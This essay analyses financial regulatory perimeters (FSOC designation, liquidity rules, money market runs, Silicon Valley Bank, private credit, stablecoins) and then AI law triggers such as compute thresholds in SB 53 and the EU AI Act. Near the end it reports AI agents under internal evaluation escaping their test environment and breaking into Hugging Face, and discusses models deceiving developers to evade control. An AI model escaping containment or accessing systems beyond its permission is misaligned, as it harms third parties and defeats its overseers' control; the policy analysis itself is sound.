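The MetLife case made the power harder to use. Judge Rosemary Collyer ruled that the council had departed from its own guidance without saying so. In the guidance, the council had said it would consider how vulnerable a company was to distress, but it assumed that MetLife was in distress and asked what would follow. The judge also found that the council had not properly estimated the losses other firms would suffer and should have considered what designation would cost MetLife. The government appealed but dropped the appeal in January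 2018.

The council's guidance has since changed with the party in power. The first Trump administration adopted a stricter test for designation in 2019, the Biden administration loosened it in 2023, and in March 2026 the council proposed to restore most of the 2019 version:

| | 2019 guidance | 2023 guidance | 2026 proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the council try to deal with a risky activity before designating a company? | Yes | No | Yes |
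| Must the benefits of designation justify its costs? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Must the council assess how likely the company is to get into distress? | Yes | No | Yes |
| What counts as a threat to stability? | Severe damage to the wider economy | Events that could "substantially impair" the financial system's support for the economy | Severe damage to the wider economy |

Debevoise's *Back to the Future* (2026), a law firm's analysis, says the proposal would lengthen and narrow the path to designation. FSOC (2026) reported that it voted unanimously to publish the proposal. On July 15, FSOC (2026) was still working toward a final version. The summary of its September 29 meeting in Newsroom America's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026) mentions votes only on the budget and the minutes.

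A good argument for starting with activities is that the runs of 2007 and 2008 spread through markets with hundreds of participants, and designating one money market fund would have done little about the others. Designation can also push business toward competitors. Sullivan & Cromwell (2026), another law firm, notes the concern that companies that aren't designated could keep offering the same products without the added costs.

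This approach is limited because the council cannot write rules for an activity itself and has to persuade another regulator to act. The 2026 proposal would add a formal step in which the council notifies an agency of a risk in writing and asks how it plans to respond, but the agency could still choose to do little.

Requiring the council to assess the likelihood of distress is harder to defend. Two days before Bear Stearns ran out of cash, the chairman of the SEC was comfortable with its capital. An assessment in 2006 would almost certainly have rated the large investment banks as unlikely to fail, so the test would probably have excluded the companies the power was meant for. The requirement makes more sense as a way of comparing costs and benefits, since supervising a company that would never get into trouble does little good.

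The guidance alone doesn't explain why the council has stopped designating companies. CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026), by a group of federal inspectors general, covers December 2019 through July 2024, a period that includes the runs of 2020 and 2023 and the first eight months of the looser guidance. The council's designations committee never met in that period, although its charter required quarterly meetings, because the council had not selected any company to consider. The auditors found no failure of duty, since other committees kept monitoring risks, and suggested requiring meetings only when a company is under review.

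### A liquidity test for large banks

For banks, the main new protection against runs was the liquidity coverage ratio, which American regulators adopted in 2014 from an international standard. It requires a bank to hold enough cash and easily sold securities to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals:

liquid assets ÷ expected net cash outflow over 30 days ≥ 100 percent

The rule sets the expected outflow by assuming that a fixed share of each kind of funding will leave. These are some of the American rates:

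| Source of the outflow | Share assumed to leave in 30 days |
|---|---|
| Stable, fully insured household deposits | 3 percent |
| Uninsured company deposits used for payroll and other payments | 25 percent |
| Other uninsured deposits of nonfinancial companies | 40 percent |
| Unused credit lines promised to conduits and similar companies | 100 percent |
| Repo backed by Treasury bonds | 0 percent |

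For example, a bank would have to plan for outflows of $1.2 billion from $40 billion of stable insured household deposits, $16 billion from $40 billion of uninsured company deposits in the 40 percent category, and the full $10 billion of a credit line to a conduit. If it expected no cash to come in, it would need $27.2 billion of liquid assets.

The rates reflect what had happened in 2007 and 2008. Regulators had required little capital against short-term promises to conduits, and now a bank had to be ready to pay the whole promise at once. The zero rate for Treasury repo rests on different reasoning from the similar-looking assumption that failed at Bear Stearns. When a repo lender leaves, the bank gets its Treasury bond back, and regulators assume it can sell the bond or borrow against it elsewhere, which is reasonable as long as the Treasury market works.

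The ratio applied in full to the largest banks, and a milder version applied to many others. A 2018 law and the Fed's 2019 rules then reduced the requirements for banks with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets, and exempted those with little short-term market funding from the ratio. Silicon Valley Bank, whose parent had about $210 billion in assets at the end of 2022, was exempt.

### The 30 percent line and the run of March 2020

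The SEC changed its rules for money market funds in 2010 and again in 2014 (both reforms are summarized in Li, Li and colleagues, 2022, *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions*). From 2010, a fund had to hold at least 10 percent of its assets in a form it could turn into cash within a day and 30 percent within a week. The 2014 rules, which took full effect in October 2016, ended the fixed $1 price for institutional funds that held private debt. They also applied a new safeguard to both institutional and household funds that held private debt. If the share of assets such a fund could turn into cash within a week fell below 30 percent, its directors could charge departing investors a fee of up to 2 percent or stop withdrawals for up to ten business days.

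These reforms show how an activity-based approach can work. After the SEC's commissioners failed to agree on a plan in 2012, the council proposed its own measures, including a floating share price and a capital buffer to absorb losses. The SEC adopted the floating price for institutions but not the buffer.

Stopping withdrawals is a version of suspending convertibility in the Diamond–Dybvig model, and it works well only if the bank knows how many people need cash. A money market fund doesn't know this. A company that needs its money for Friday's payroll would be badly hurt by a ten-day suspension even if it later got all its money back, so it has a reason to withdraw before the suspension starts. Funds also had to publish their liquid share every business day, so investors could see when a fund was nearing the threshold for stopping withdrawals.

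A fund could reach the 30 percent line quickly. Suppose it has $100 in assets, of which $36 is liquid. If it pays departing investors from its liquid assets, it reaches the line after paying out about $8.60, since (36 − 8.60)/(100 − 8.60) ≈ 0.30. It still has more than $27 of liquid assets, but using them would take it below 30 percent. To avoid that, it would have to sell some of its less liquid investments, probably at a loss in a falling market. As a result, funds were reluctant to use the reserve that the rule was meant to guarantee.

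Companies and investors rushed for cash when Covid-19 spread in March 2020. In two weeks, they withdrew about $100 billion, or 30 percent of assets, from the institutional prime funds open to outside investors, according to the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, a committee of senior financial officials. These funds already had floating prices, so the fixed $1 price cannot have been the only reason investors ran in 2008.

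Li, Li and colleagues (2021) found in *Liquidity Restrictions, Runs, and Central Bank Interventions* that the possible limits on withdrawals had made the run worse. Investors left faster from funds whose liquid assets were closer to the 30 percent line. The researchers interpret this as a "strategic complementarity," meaning that each investor had more reason to leave if others were leaving too. Each withdrawal used up some of the fund's liquid assets and brought the restrictions closer for everyone else.

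Investors have reason to leave a fund that is short of liquid assets, whatever the rules are, so some of these withdrawals would probably have happened without the 30 percent line. The interpretation is still convincing, because the line gave investors a new reason to worry about a published number, and anyone who needed cash could see the harm in being locked in. No fund imposed a fee or stopped withdrawals, but the possibility that one might was enough to make investors withdraw.

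The Fed ended the run with a facility much like the one it used for money market funds in 2008. VoxEU's *Prime money funds during Covid-19*, a short account of the same research, calls for further regulatory work to make the industry more stable.

In July 2023 the SEC removed funds' power to stop withdrawals in this way and cut the link between fees and liquid assets. It raised the minimum share of assets that funds must be able to turn into cash within a day to 25 percent, and within a week to 50 percent. Institutional funds holding private or tax-exempt debt now generally have to charge a fee when net withdrawals exceed 5 percent of assets in a day, unless the cost of meeting them is trivial. This should work better, because departing investors pay costs they would otherwise leave to those who stay, and nobody can know in the morning whether that day's withdrawals will pass the limit. But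 investors might still try to avoid the fee by leaving on a quiet day before an expected rush. Several fund companies avoided it by turning their institutional prime funds into government funds.

### Silicon Valley Bank, March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank served technology startups and their investors. Its deposits roughly tripled between the end of 2019 and the end of 2021, and it put much of the money into long-term Treasury and government-backed mortgage bonds. These were very unlikely to default, but they lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. The bank recorded most of them at cost because it intended to hold them until they matured. By the end of 2022, the unrecorded losses on those bonds were about $15 billion, compared with roughly $16 billion of owners' capital.

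On March 8, 2023, the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling other bonds and needed to raise capital. About 94 percent of its deposits were above the insurance limit of $250,000. Many of the depositors were companies that knew each other, shared the same investors and could move money from a phone. *Shadow Banking and Securities Law* (Rauterberg and Zhang, 2025) reports that customers tried to withdraw $42 billion on March 9. Regulators seized the bank, which had nearly $175 billion in deposits, on the afternoon of March 10.

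The one-day figure is about 24 percent of those deposits, and the bank expected requests for another $100 billion on the morning it closed. The liquidity ratio assumes that 40 percent of the least stable uninsured company deposits will leave over a whole month. The Fed's review of the failure, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision, estimated that under the rules in force before 2019 the bank would have been 9 percent short of the required liquid assets in December 2022 and 17 percent short in February 2023. The old rule would therefore have forced the bank to act earlier, but no bank could have met withdrawals on this scale by following the ratio alone.

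Supervisors had 31 open findings against the bank when it failed, about three times as many as at similar banks, and many concerned its governance and risk management. In late 2021, examiners found serious flaws in how the bank tested its ability to survive withdrawals, yet they still rated its liquidity as satisfactory. They knew it was exposed to rising interest rates and were planning to lower its rating for that risk, but the bank failed first. The review concluded that supervisors had not fully understood how vulnerable the bank was and had been too slow to make it fix the problems they did find.

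The review also blamed the weaker rules of 2019 and a change in policy that had made supervisors less assertive. Barr favored stricter regulation, and Michelle Bowman, another Fed governor, objected that the rest of the Board had not reviewed the work before publication. The findings are hard to dispute, though, and they show that most of the problem was publicly visible. Anyone could have calculated the bond losses and the share of uninsured deposits from the bank's published accounts.

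Silicon Valley Bank was a weak bank that had a run, which fits the historical pattern Correia, Luck and Verner found. The run also exposed the old gap in deposit insurance for companies with large balances. The government closed the gap after the fact, as it had in October 2008, by guaranteeing every deposit at Silicon Valley Bank and at Signature Bank, which failed the same weekend. The Fed also offered banks loans of up to a year against their bonds at face value, so they would not have to sell the bonds at a loss.

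Geithner had reassured an audience in 2006 that investors in a crisis now ran to banks, but in 2023 many ran from banks to money market funds. Rauterberg and Zhang report that investors moved nearly $130 billion into these funds in the week after the failure, bringing the total to a record $5.4 trillion. The funds had no deposit insurance, but many held little except government debt, which was safer than a large uninsured deposit at a bank that looked weak.

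### Non-bank finance in 2026

Public attention has grown fastest for private credit. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, uses the term for loans that non-banks negotiate directly with medium-sized companies. The FSB's *Report on Vulnerabilities in Private Credit* (2026) estimates the market at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion at the end of 2024, with about half or more of it in the United States, where it had tripled since 2019. The report lists tighter bank regulation after the crisis as one cause, along with low interest rates, faster decisions and the growth of private equity.

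Much of this lending is less exposed to runs than the markets of 2007. Most private credit funds have traditionally locked in investors' money for years, so investors cannot pull out on bad news. Much of the money comes from pension funds and insurers, which can wait. But managers increasingly sell funds that allow withdrawals, and Insurance Journal's *FSB Watchdog Flags Risks in Banks' Growing Private Credit Ties* (2026) reports that the FSB singled out the marketing of these funds to wealthy individuals in the United States. A fund that offers regular withdrawals but holds loans it cannot sell quickly is doing maturity transformation.

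Private credit's links to banks are hard to measure. FSB members could identify about $220 billion of bank credit lines to private credit funds, including unused amounts, while commercial data suggest more than twice that. Either amount is small relative to banks' assets and capital. The more serious uncertainty is about the loans themselves. Funds value them infrequently and with a lot of discretion, and some borrowers have begun paying interest by adding to their debt. Default rates are low but rising on broader measures. The FSB says private credit at its present size is "untested" in a long downturn, so nobody knows how bad the losses would be.

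In *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, Bailey (2026) named private credit among the weak points that could help a fall in markets spread across borders. In its July assessment, the Bank of England found that weaknesses in credit markets had persisted and in some cases grown since December 2025, but that the British financial system had remained resilient (Regulation Tomorrow, *BoE publishes latest Financial Stability Report*, 2026).

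Stablecoins are closer to money market funds. They are digital tokens that an issuer promises to redeem at a fixed price, usually $1. Di Lucido and colleagues cite a 2021 report by the President's Working Group that described them as entirely outside the regulatory perimeter. In March 2023 the run on Silicon Valley Bank spread to one of them, USDC. Its issuer, Circle, held $3.3 billion of the reserves backing the token in an uninsured deposit at the bank. The token fell below 90 cents before the government's guarantee restored the price.

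Congress brought stablecoins under federal rules in July 2025 with the GENIUS Act, which takes effect by January 2027. Issuers must hold a dollar of cash, short-term Treasury debt or similar assets for every dollar of tokens. They may not pay interest, a ban like the one Congress placed on checking accounts in 1933. Holders get no deposit insurance. The reserves should prevent a collapse like that of TerraUSD in 2022, which had no such backing. But an issuer facing heavy redemptions would still have to sell Treasury bills or withdraw deposits quickly. The FSB published a report on cross-border risks from stablecoins in October 2026.

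The newest worry is borrowing to build data centers for AI. According to the Fed's stability report of November 2026, as summarized by the Chinese business outlet 第一财经 in *美联储发布重磅报告* (2026), more than $680 billion of debt had been issued for advanced computing by October, up from $130 billion in all of 2023. This borrowing made up about 31 percent of new investment-grade debt from nonfinancial companies, up from less than 6 percent in 2023. The Bank of England, using a narrower measure, expects the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8 percent of investment-grade corporate bonds, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

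Some of the structures resemble conduits. Special-purpose companies borrow the money and own the buildings or chips, while a cloud company supports them with leases, purchase agreements and guarantees that don't all appear as debt on its balance sheet. The Bank of England estimates that the cloud companies' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion. Chip makers also promise lenders a minimum resale value for chips used as collateral, and invest in some of their own customers. If demand for AI is weaker than expected, the chips would lose value just when the chip makers had to honor those promises.

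An important difference from 2007 is that holders of long-term bonds can't demand their money back early, so they could suffer large losses without causing a run on the borrower. A run would be more likely at investment funds that own the bonds and let their investors withdraw, or at hedge funds that bought AI shares and bonds with borrowed money. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that leverage and redemptions could expose liquidity problems in investment funds. In one week of November 2026, companies on the Nasdaq lost more than $4 trillion in market value and some hedge funds cut their borrowing, but the Bank of England found little effect on other markets.

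### How far to extend the rules

Most economists and legal scholars who study shadow banking want bank-style rules to cover any firm that issues money-like debt, according to Rauterberg and Zhang, who agree in principle because the Fed has strong supervisory tools and can lend without running out of money. But bank regulators have no clear legal authority over most of these firms, and the more ambitious proposals have made little progress since the crisis.

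Rauterberg and Zhang therefore propose relying more on securities law, which already covers much of shadow banking. Money market fund shares are securities, and so is most commercial paper. Because securities law defines its scope by function, a product designed to avoid banking law often falls under the SEC instead. But while the SEC can set detailed rules for money market funds, it has only limited and indirect authority over hedge funds.

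The history of money market funds supports Rauterberg and Zhang's point about authority but also shows its limits. The SEC needed no new law to order the funds to hold liquid assets, but it also wrote the 30 percent rule. They acknowledge doubts about whether the agency is well suited to preventing financial crises. The SEC still cannot lend to a firm whose creditors are leaving, which was its problem with Bear Stearns.

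Gustavo Pessoa, an economist at Fundação Getulio Vargas in Brazil, makes a more modest proposal in *The Regulatory Perimeter Problem in Market-Based Finance*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Supervisors would collect data on risky activities such as repo borrowing wherever they take place, share it across agencies and include non-banks in stress tests, but would not regulate every fund like a bank. This would address the lack of data in 2006, though better data would not have helped much at Silicon Valley Bank, where supervisors already had the data they needed.

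Others think the rules already go too far. ICI's *FSOC Moves Toward More Tailored Systemic Risk Framework* (2026), from the fund industry's trade body, welcomed the proposal to make designation harder. The Treasury argues, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*, that the change draws on existing regulators' expertise and gives non-banks more certainty. The proposal treats burdensome regulation as a possible risk to stability, because it could slow economic growth. Public Citizen's *Comment to FSOC*, written with two other campaign groups, objects that the proposal will make dangerous firms harder to designate.

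Bank supervision is loosening too. Sanneh (2026), in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*, reports that new standards from the FDIC and the Comptroller of the Currency direct examiners to focus on material financial risks. Supporters can point to Silicon Valley Bank, where examiners listed many problems but did not stop the risk that destroyed the bank. But the same case shows the danger of relaxing liquidity rules and acting slowly. Campbell (2026), in *Fed's Barr*, describes Barr's warning that lower capital requirements and lighter supervision could give lending a brief "sugar high" with serious long-term consequences.

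Strict bank rules do push some lending elsewhere, as critics of regulation argue and the growth of private credit suggests. Whether that makes the system more dangerous depends mainly on how the new lender is funded. A five-year business loan is probably safer in a fund whose investors have committed their money for seven years than in a bank that depends on uninsured deposits. If the fund starts offering quarterly withdrawals, it loses much of that advantage, even though the loan and the fund's legal form have not changed.

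## What AI oversight covers today, and what falls outside it

Lawmakers who write rules for advanced AI also have to draw a regulatory perimeter. Each law needs a trigger, a legal test that brings a company, model or activity under its rules. The most common trigger is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The two usual thresholds are 10^25 FLOP (ten million billion billion operations) and 10^26 FLOP, ten times as many.

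The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most capable general-purpose models, but Congress has not. These laws are largely based on the assumptions that training compute is a good guide to what a model can do, that a few large companies build the models that matter, and that the danger begins when a company releases a model. By December 2026, each assumption had important exceptions, some of which lawmakers had foreseen.

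### The triggers

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has placed extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk," meaning a risk of harm on a very large scale. This category includes models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (Kumar and Manning, 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*). The threshold is only a presumption, so a company can argue that its model doesn't belong in the category. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of, for example, its capabilities or number of users.

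California's law is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a frontier developer as a company that has trained one or started to. A frontier developer whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has heavier duties:

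| | Any frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| When it releases a frontier model | Publish a short report on the model's intended uses and restrictions | Also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk |
| Safety plan | None required | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Internal use | No regular reports | Send the state summaries of its risk assessments |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 15 days |
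| Employees who raise safety concerns | No retaliation | No retaliation, and an anonymous reporting channel |
| Fines under the main part of the law | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct by the model, such as helping with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

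*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, describes the laws of all three states as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, credits SB 53 with inspiring the other two laws. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025, also combines a compute test with a test of the developer's size. The act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

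SB 53 sets out three useful criteria for a trigger. A company should be able to work out before training whether the law will apply to it, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to check the answer. Training compute does well on the first two. A developer has to arrange the hardware before it starts training, so it usually knows roughly how much compute a model will use, but it can test for dangerous capabilities only once there is a model.

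### Frontier models below 10^26

The assumption that compute tracks capability became harder to defend on December 4, 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes the article as adding that many used "considerably less" and cites a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage. California's test also counts those stages, so the figure can be compared directly with the legal threshold.

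Anthropic almost certainly remains a frontier developer. Kaplan wrote about "most" models, so others may exceed the threshold, and another participant in the LessWrong discussion guessed that the largest Claude models had used more than 10^26. A company also qualifies as soon as it starts training such a model. Anthropic's revenue is far above $500 million, so the heavier duties apply too.

Most of SB 53's duties don't apply to everything a frontier developer builds. They concern frontier models, and a model trained with less than 10^26 operations is not one, however capable it is. The developer does not have to apply its safety framework to such a model or publish a report when releasing it. The law encourages developers to report incidents involving these models but does not require it. Only the whistleblower chapter is broader, covering dangers from any general-purpose model that a frontier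 developer works on.

Applying the text of SB 53 to four hypothetical cases gives these results:

| Case | Safety framework | Report at release | Incident reports | Whistleblower chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A large developer releases a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP | Required | Required | Required | Applies |
| The same company releases a model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP | Not required for this model | Not required | Encouraged | Applies |
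| A start-up with little revenue trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and only uses it internally | Not required | Not required | Required | Applies |
| A company with no frontier model of its own slightly modifies another company's model | Not required | Not required | Not required | Does not apply |

Kaplan's disclosure makes the second case important. A company may voluntarily publish the same safety information about the smaller model, but it can also stop. The EU threshold is less exposed to this problem because a model that used half or a quarter of 10^26 FLOP is still well above 10^25, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below that threshold.

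A fixed compute threshold becomes less effective over time, mainly because developers learn to get more out of the same compute. If a given level of ability takes *C* operations today and methods improve by a factor of *g* each year, it will take *C*/*g*^*t* operations after *t* years. With a threefold yearly improvement, a model that needs 10^27 FLOP today would need only 10^26 in a little over two years. The participant in the LessWrong discussion made a similar calculation, guessing that a leading Claude model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that newer methods are three times as efficient. Another developer could then match that model with 10^26 FLOP and fall outside California's threshold, which covers only models above that amount.

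Some forms of training may also go uncounted. A developer can use a large model's answers to train a smaller one, a technique called distillation. California's definition counts the original training run and any later changes to the same model, but doesn't mention the compute used to train a separate model that supplied the answers. The AI Act's explanatory text does include the compute used to generate artificial training data.

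Kaplan's article also raises doubts about whether outsiders can tell if a model exceeds the compute threshold. He wrote that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models had typically been too high, even though they came from researchers who follow the industry closely. SB 53 does not require developers to state a model's training compute at release, so the public depends on the company for that information.

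A model's capability also depends on how much computing power it gets when it runs. The UK's AI Security Institute tested AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps, and reports in *More compute, more capability* that raising the limit on how much compute an agent could use changed its measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks it could solve. Training compute doesn't measure this. Two companies could run the same model, and the one with more hardware might get much more out of it.

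Training compute is still worth measuring. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends, calls it a useful proxy for capability, and Kaplan described compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Its relationship to capability is probably still strong across large differences, since a model trained with 10^26 FLOP is very likely to be more capable than one trained with 10^22 in the same year. Compute is much less reliable for deciding whether a model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP is safer than one trained with 1.2 × 10^26.

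One alternative is to measure the model instead of its inputs. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Each company would commit not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss has an advantage over compute because it also reflects better training methods. A more efficient training run reaches a lower loss with the same number of operations.

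But pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A developer could make a model much more capable in that stage without changing its loss. Loss is also harder to write into law. Companies would have to measure it on the same text to make their figures comparable, and before training they could only forecast it. Pachocki proposed voluntary limits, for which these difficulties matter less.

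### Should the threshold be 10^25?

Lowering the American threshold to the European one would probably bring many of the missing models back under the rules. A federal bill written by Anthropic, which was circulating in Congress in October 2026, would set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and harm start-ups. He thought some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies.

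A rough calculation shows why start-ups might worry. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform around 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second during training. The table assumes that a company rents these chips for $2 an hour each:

| Training compute | Chip-hours | Chips needed to finish in 90 days | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 6.9 million | About 3,200 | About $14 million |
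| 10^26 FLOP | 69 million | About 32,000 | About $140 million |

The cost leaves out staff, data and failed experiments, and newer chips would change the figures. Still, many well-funded start-ups could afford $14 million, but far fewer could afford $140 million. Sacks is therefore probably right that a fixed threshold of 10^25 would cover more and more companies as hardware gets cheaper.

Forecasts of the number of models suggest the same. Kumar and Manning estimated in April 2025 that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Their forecast may be too high if it relied on the kind of public estimates that Kaplan says overstated Claude's compute. Epoch AI concluded from its own projections that regulators using a compute threshold would have to handle a large number of models or keep raising the threshold.

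If regulators raise the compute threshold to keep pace with the largest training runs, they will miss more of the efficient models that reach the frontier with less compute, but if they leave it low, they will have to deal with many models that are no longer remarkable. No single threshold solves both problems, because the largest training runs are growing while the compute needed for any given ability is falling.

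In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) offer the best defense of thresholds. They argue that a threshold should pick out potentially risky models for closer attention, for example by requiring the developer to notify a regulator. Evaluations and risk assessments would then determine what precautions the developer needs to take. They also recommend updating the thresholds and combining them with other measures. On this view, it doesn't matter much if some models above the threshold are harmless, because closer evaluation will identify them.

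This answers Sacks better than it answers the problem Kaplan raised. If the filter catches a harmless model, the developer has to do some paperwork and perhaps an evaluation. If it misses a dangerous one, nobody has to do the evaluation that would have revealed the danger. A first filter should therefore have a low threshold and impose only light duties. California's 10^26 threshold is high for this purpose, but its lighter tier of duties is a reasonable model for companies just above a lower threshold. How much a 10^25 threshold would hurt start-ups depends mainly on those duties. A two-page report at release would be a small burden, but a full safety program with outside testing could be a large one.

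### Models used before release

The easiest way to test the assumption about release is to look at internal deployment, the use of an AI system inside the company that built it. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) compared how four sets of rules treat internal deployment: the EU AI Act with its code of practice, SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act.

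A model inside the company can be riskier than the version customers get. For internal use, companies often remove some safeguards and use "helpful-only" models, which try to comply with any request. An internal system may also be able to read the company's private code, change experimental programs or start training new models. Customers, journalists and outside researchers never see the system, so they can't report problems. Kwon and Casper also point out that companies use these systems to build later ones, so decisions about internal use affect what the public eventually gets.

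They identify three gaps in the rules. First, some laws are unclear about whether they cover internal use, or exempt research without clearly distinguishing it from everyday operations. Second, assessments happen at fixed moments. A company might assess an internal model in January, then keep training it on its own data and connect it to new tools every week. By March, the assessment could describe a system that no longer exists. Third, regulators often cannot find out which internal systems exist unless the company tells them.

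| Rules | Is internal use covered? | How do they handle changes to the system? | What can regulators learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Probably, when a company puts a system into service for its own use. Systems solely for scientific research are exempt | The company must reassess a model with systemic risk after a material change, but it judges what is material | Detailed reports come when the model reaches the market. Before that, regulators mainly have a general safety framework and reports of serious incidents |
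| California SB 53 | Yes, but the law does not define "extensively" using a model | Quarterly risk summaries and a yearly review of the safety framework | Confidential summaries without the underlying data |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes, with the same undefined term | The same as California | Similar summaries. Developers must register, but need not list their internal systems |
| Proposed federal act | Enforcement begins only with outside release | Yearly updates to Congress, on the assumption that deployment is a single event | Officials could demand code and data, but would first have to know which company to ask |

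This comparison dates from January 2026 and leaves out Illinois. It is an analysis of legal texts, so it shows where a company could avoid scrutiny, but not that any company has. Some gaps may close in practice if regulators or courts interpret the vague terms strictly.

These laws do address internal use. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risk from using their own frontier models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. They must also review their risk assessments before using a frontier model extensively inside the company. A law designed purely around products would probably not address internal use this directly.

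The weakness of California's AI law is that it gives the state limited information from developers. A large developer has to send summaries of its internal-use assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer itself chooses. It doesn't have to send the underlying test results. A start-up with revenue below $500 million doesn't have to send even the summaries. If it never released its model, it wouldn't have to publish a report either, so California might learn of the model only from an incident report or a whistleblower.

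In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating internally escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were not a released product, and the incident did not trigger California's disclosure rules, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

OpenAI disclosed the incident itself. In August it asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models that are still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. It proposed defining these incidents narrowly, as behavior that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. Constantin reports that OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it passed and was the first major AI company to ask for changes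 to the law.

The text of SB 53 suggests that the lack of a release was only part of the problem. The duty to report incidents applies to frontier models whether or not a company has released them, and the state's reporting form must include a question about whether the incident involved internal use. But the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Loss of control of a model, or unauthorized access to its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), counts only if someone dies or is injured. Other harm counts only if it comes from a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it.

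A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, if the deception clearly raises the risk of catastrophe and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it. A serious break-in with no injuries and limited damage could fall outside every part of this definition. The whistleblower chapter's definition is slightly broader because it also counts property damage from unauthorized access to a model's weights. Extending the law to more stages of development would therefore not be enough unless the legislature also changed what developers must report.

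State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, agrees that the law should have covered the incident, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). He had earlier written a broader bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed.

### Who else can build or change a model

Lawmakers deliberately focused SB 53 on the largest companies, based on where they judged the danger to be in 2025. According to the bill's findings, they wanted to track the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. They also recognized that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in the future and need further legislation.

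One reason to question that judgment is that the leading companies do not control much of the world's AI hardware. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that the total is probably less than half even with the AI labs at Google and Meta included.

The other half is enough hardware for new developers to appear, but the figures do not show that unknown companies are already training frontier models with it. Much of the world's AI hardware runs existing models for customers, and it is spread across many owners. Training a frontier model also takes expertise and thousands of chips working together for months. Epoch AI expects the top companies' share to grow and says they could control a much larger part of the total within a few years.

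The revenue test could miss a start-up that raises several billion dollars from investors and trains a model above 10^26 FLOP but has almost no sales. It would be a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would not need a safety framework and could not be fined under the main part of the law. Revenue is a reasonable guide to whether a company can afford the paperwork, but investment or spending on compute would better indicate whether it can build something dangerous.

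Open-weight models raise a different difficulty. Anyone can download such a model's parameters, run it and modify it, so the company that uses the model may have no connection to the company that trained it. If the original developer used more than 10^26 FLOP, California's duties apply to that developer when it releases the model, but they generally don't pass to someone who modifies it afterward.

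Suppose a developer trains an open-weight model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just below the threshold in California's SB 53, and another company uses 2 × 10^25 more to improve it. The law counts both the original training and later changes, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26, so the result is arguably a frontier model. But the definition of a frontier developer depends on how much compute "the person has used," and neither company used enough on its own. On that reading, nobody has the duties of a frontier developer, even though the model is above the threshold.

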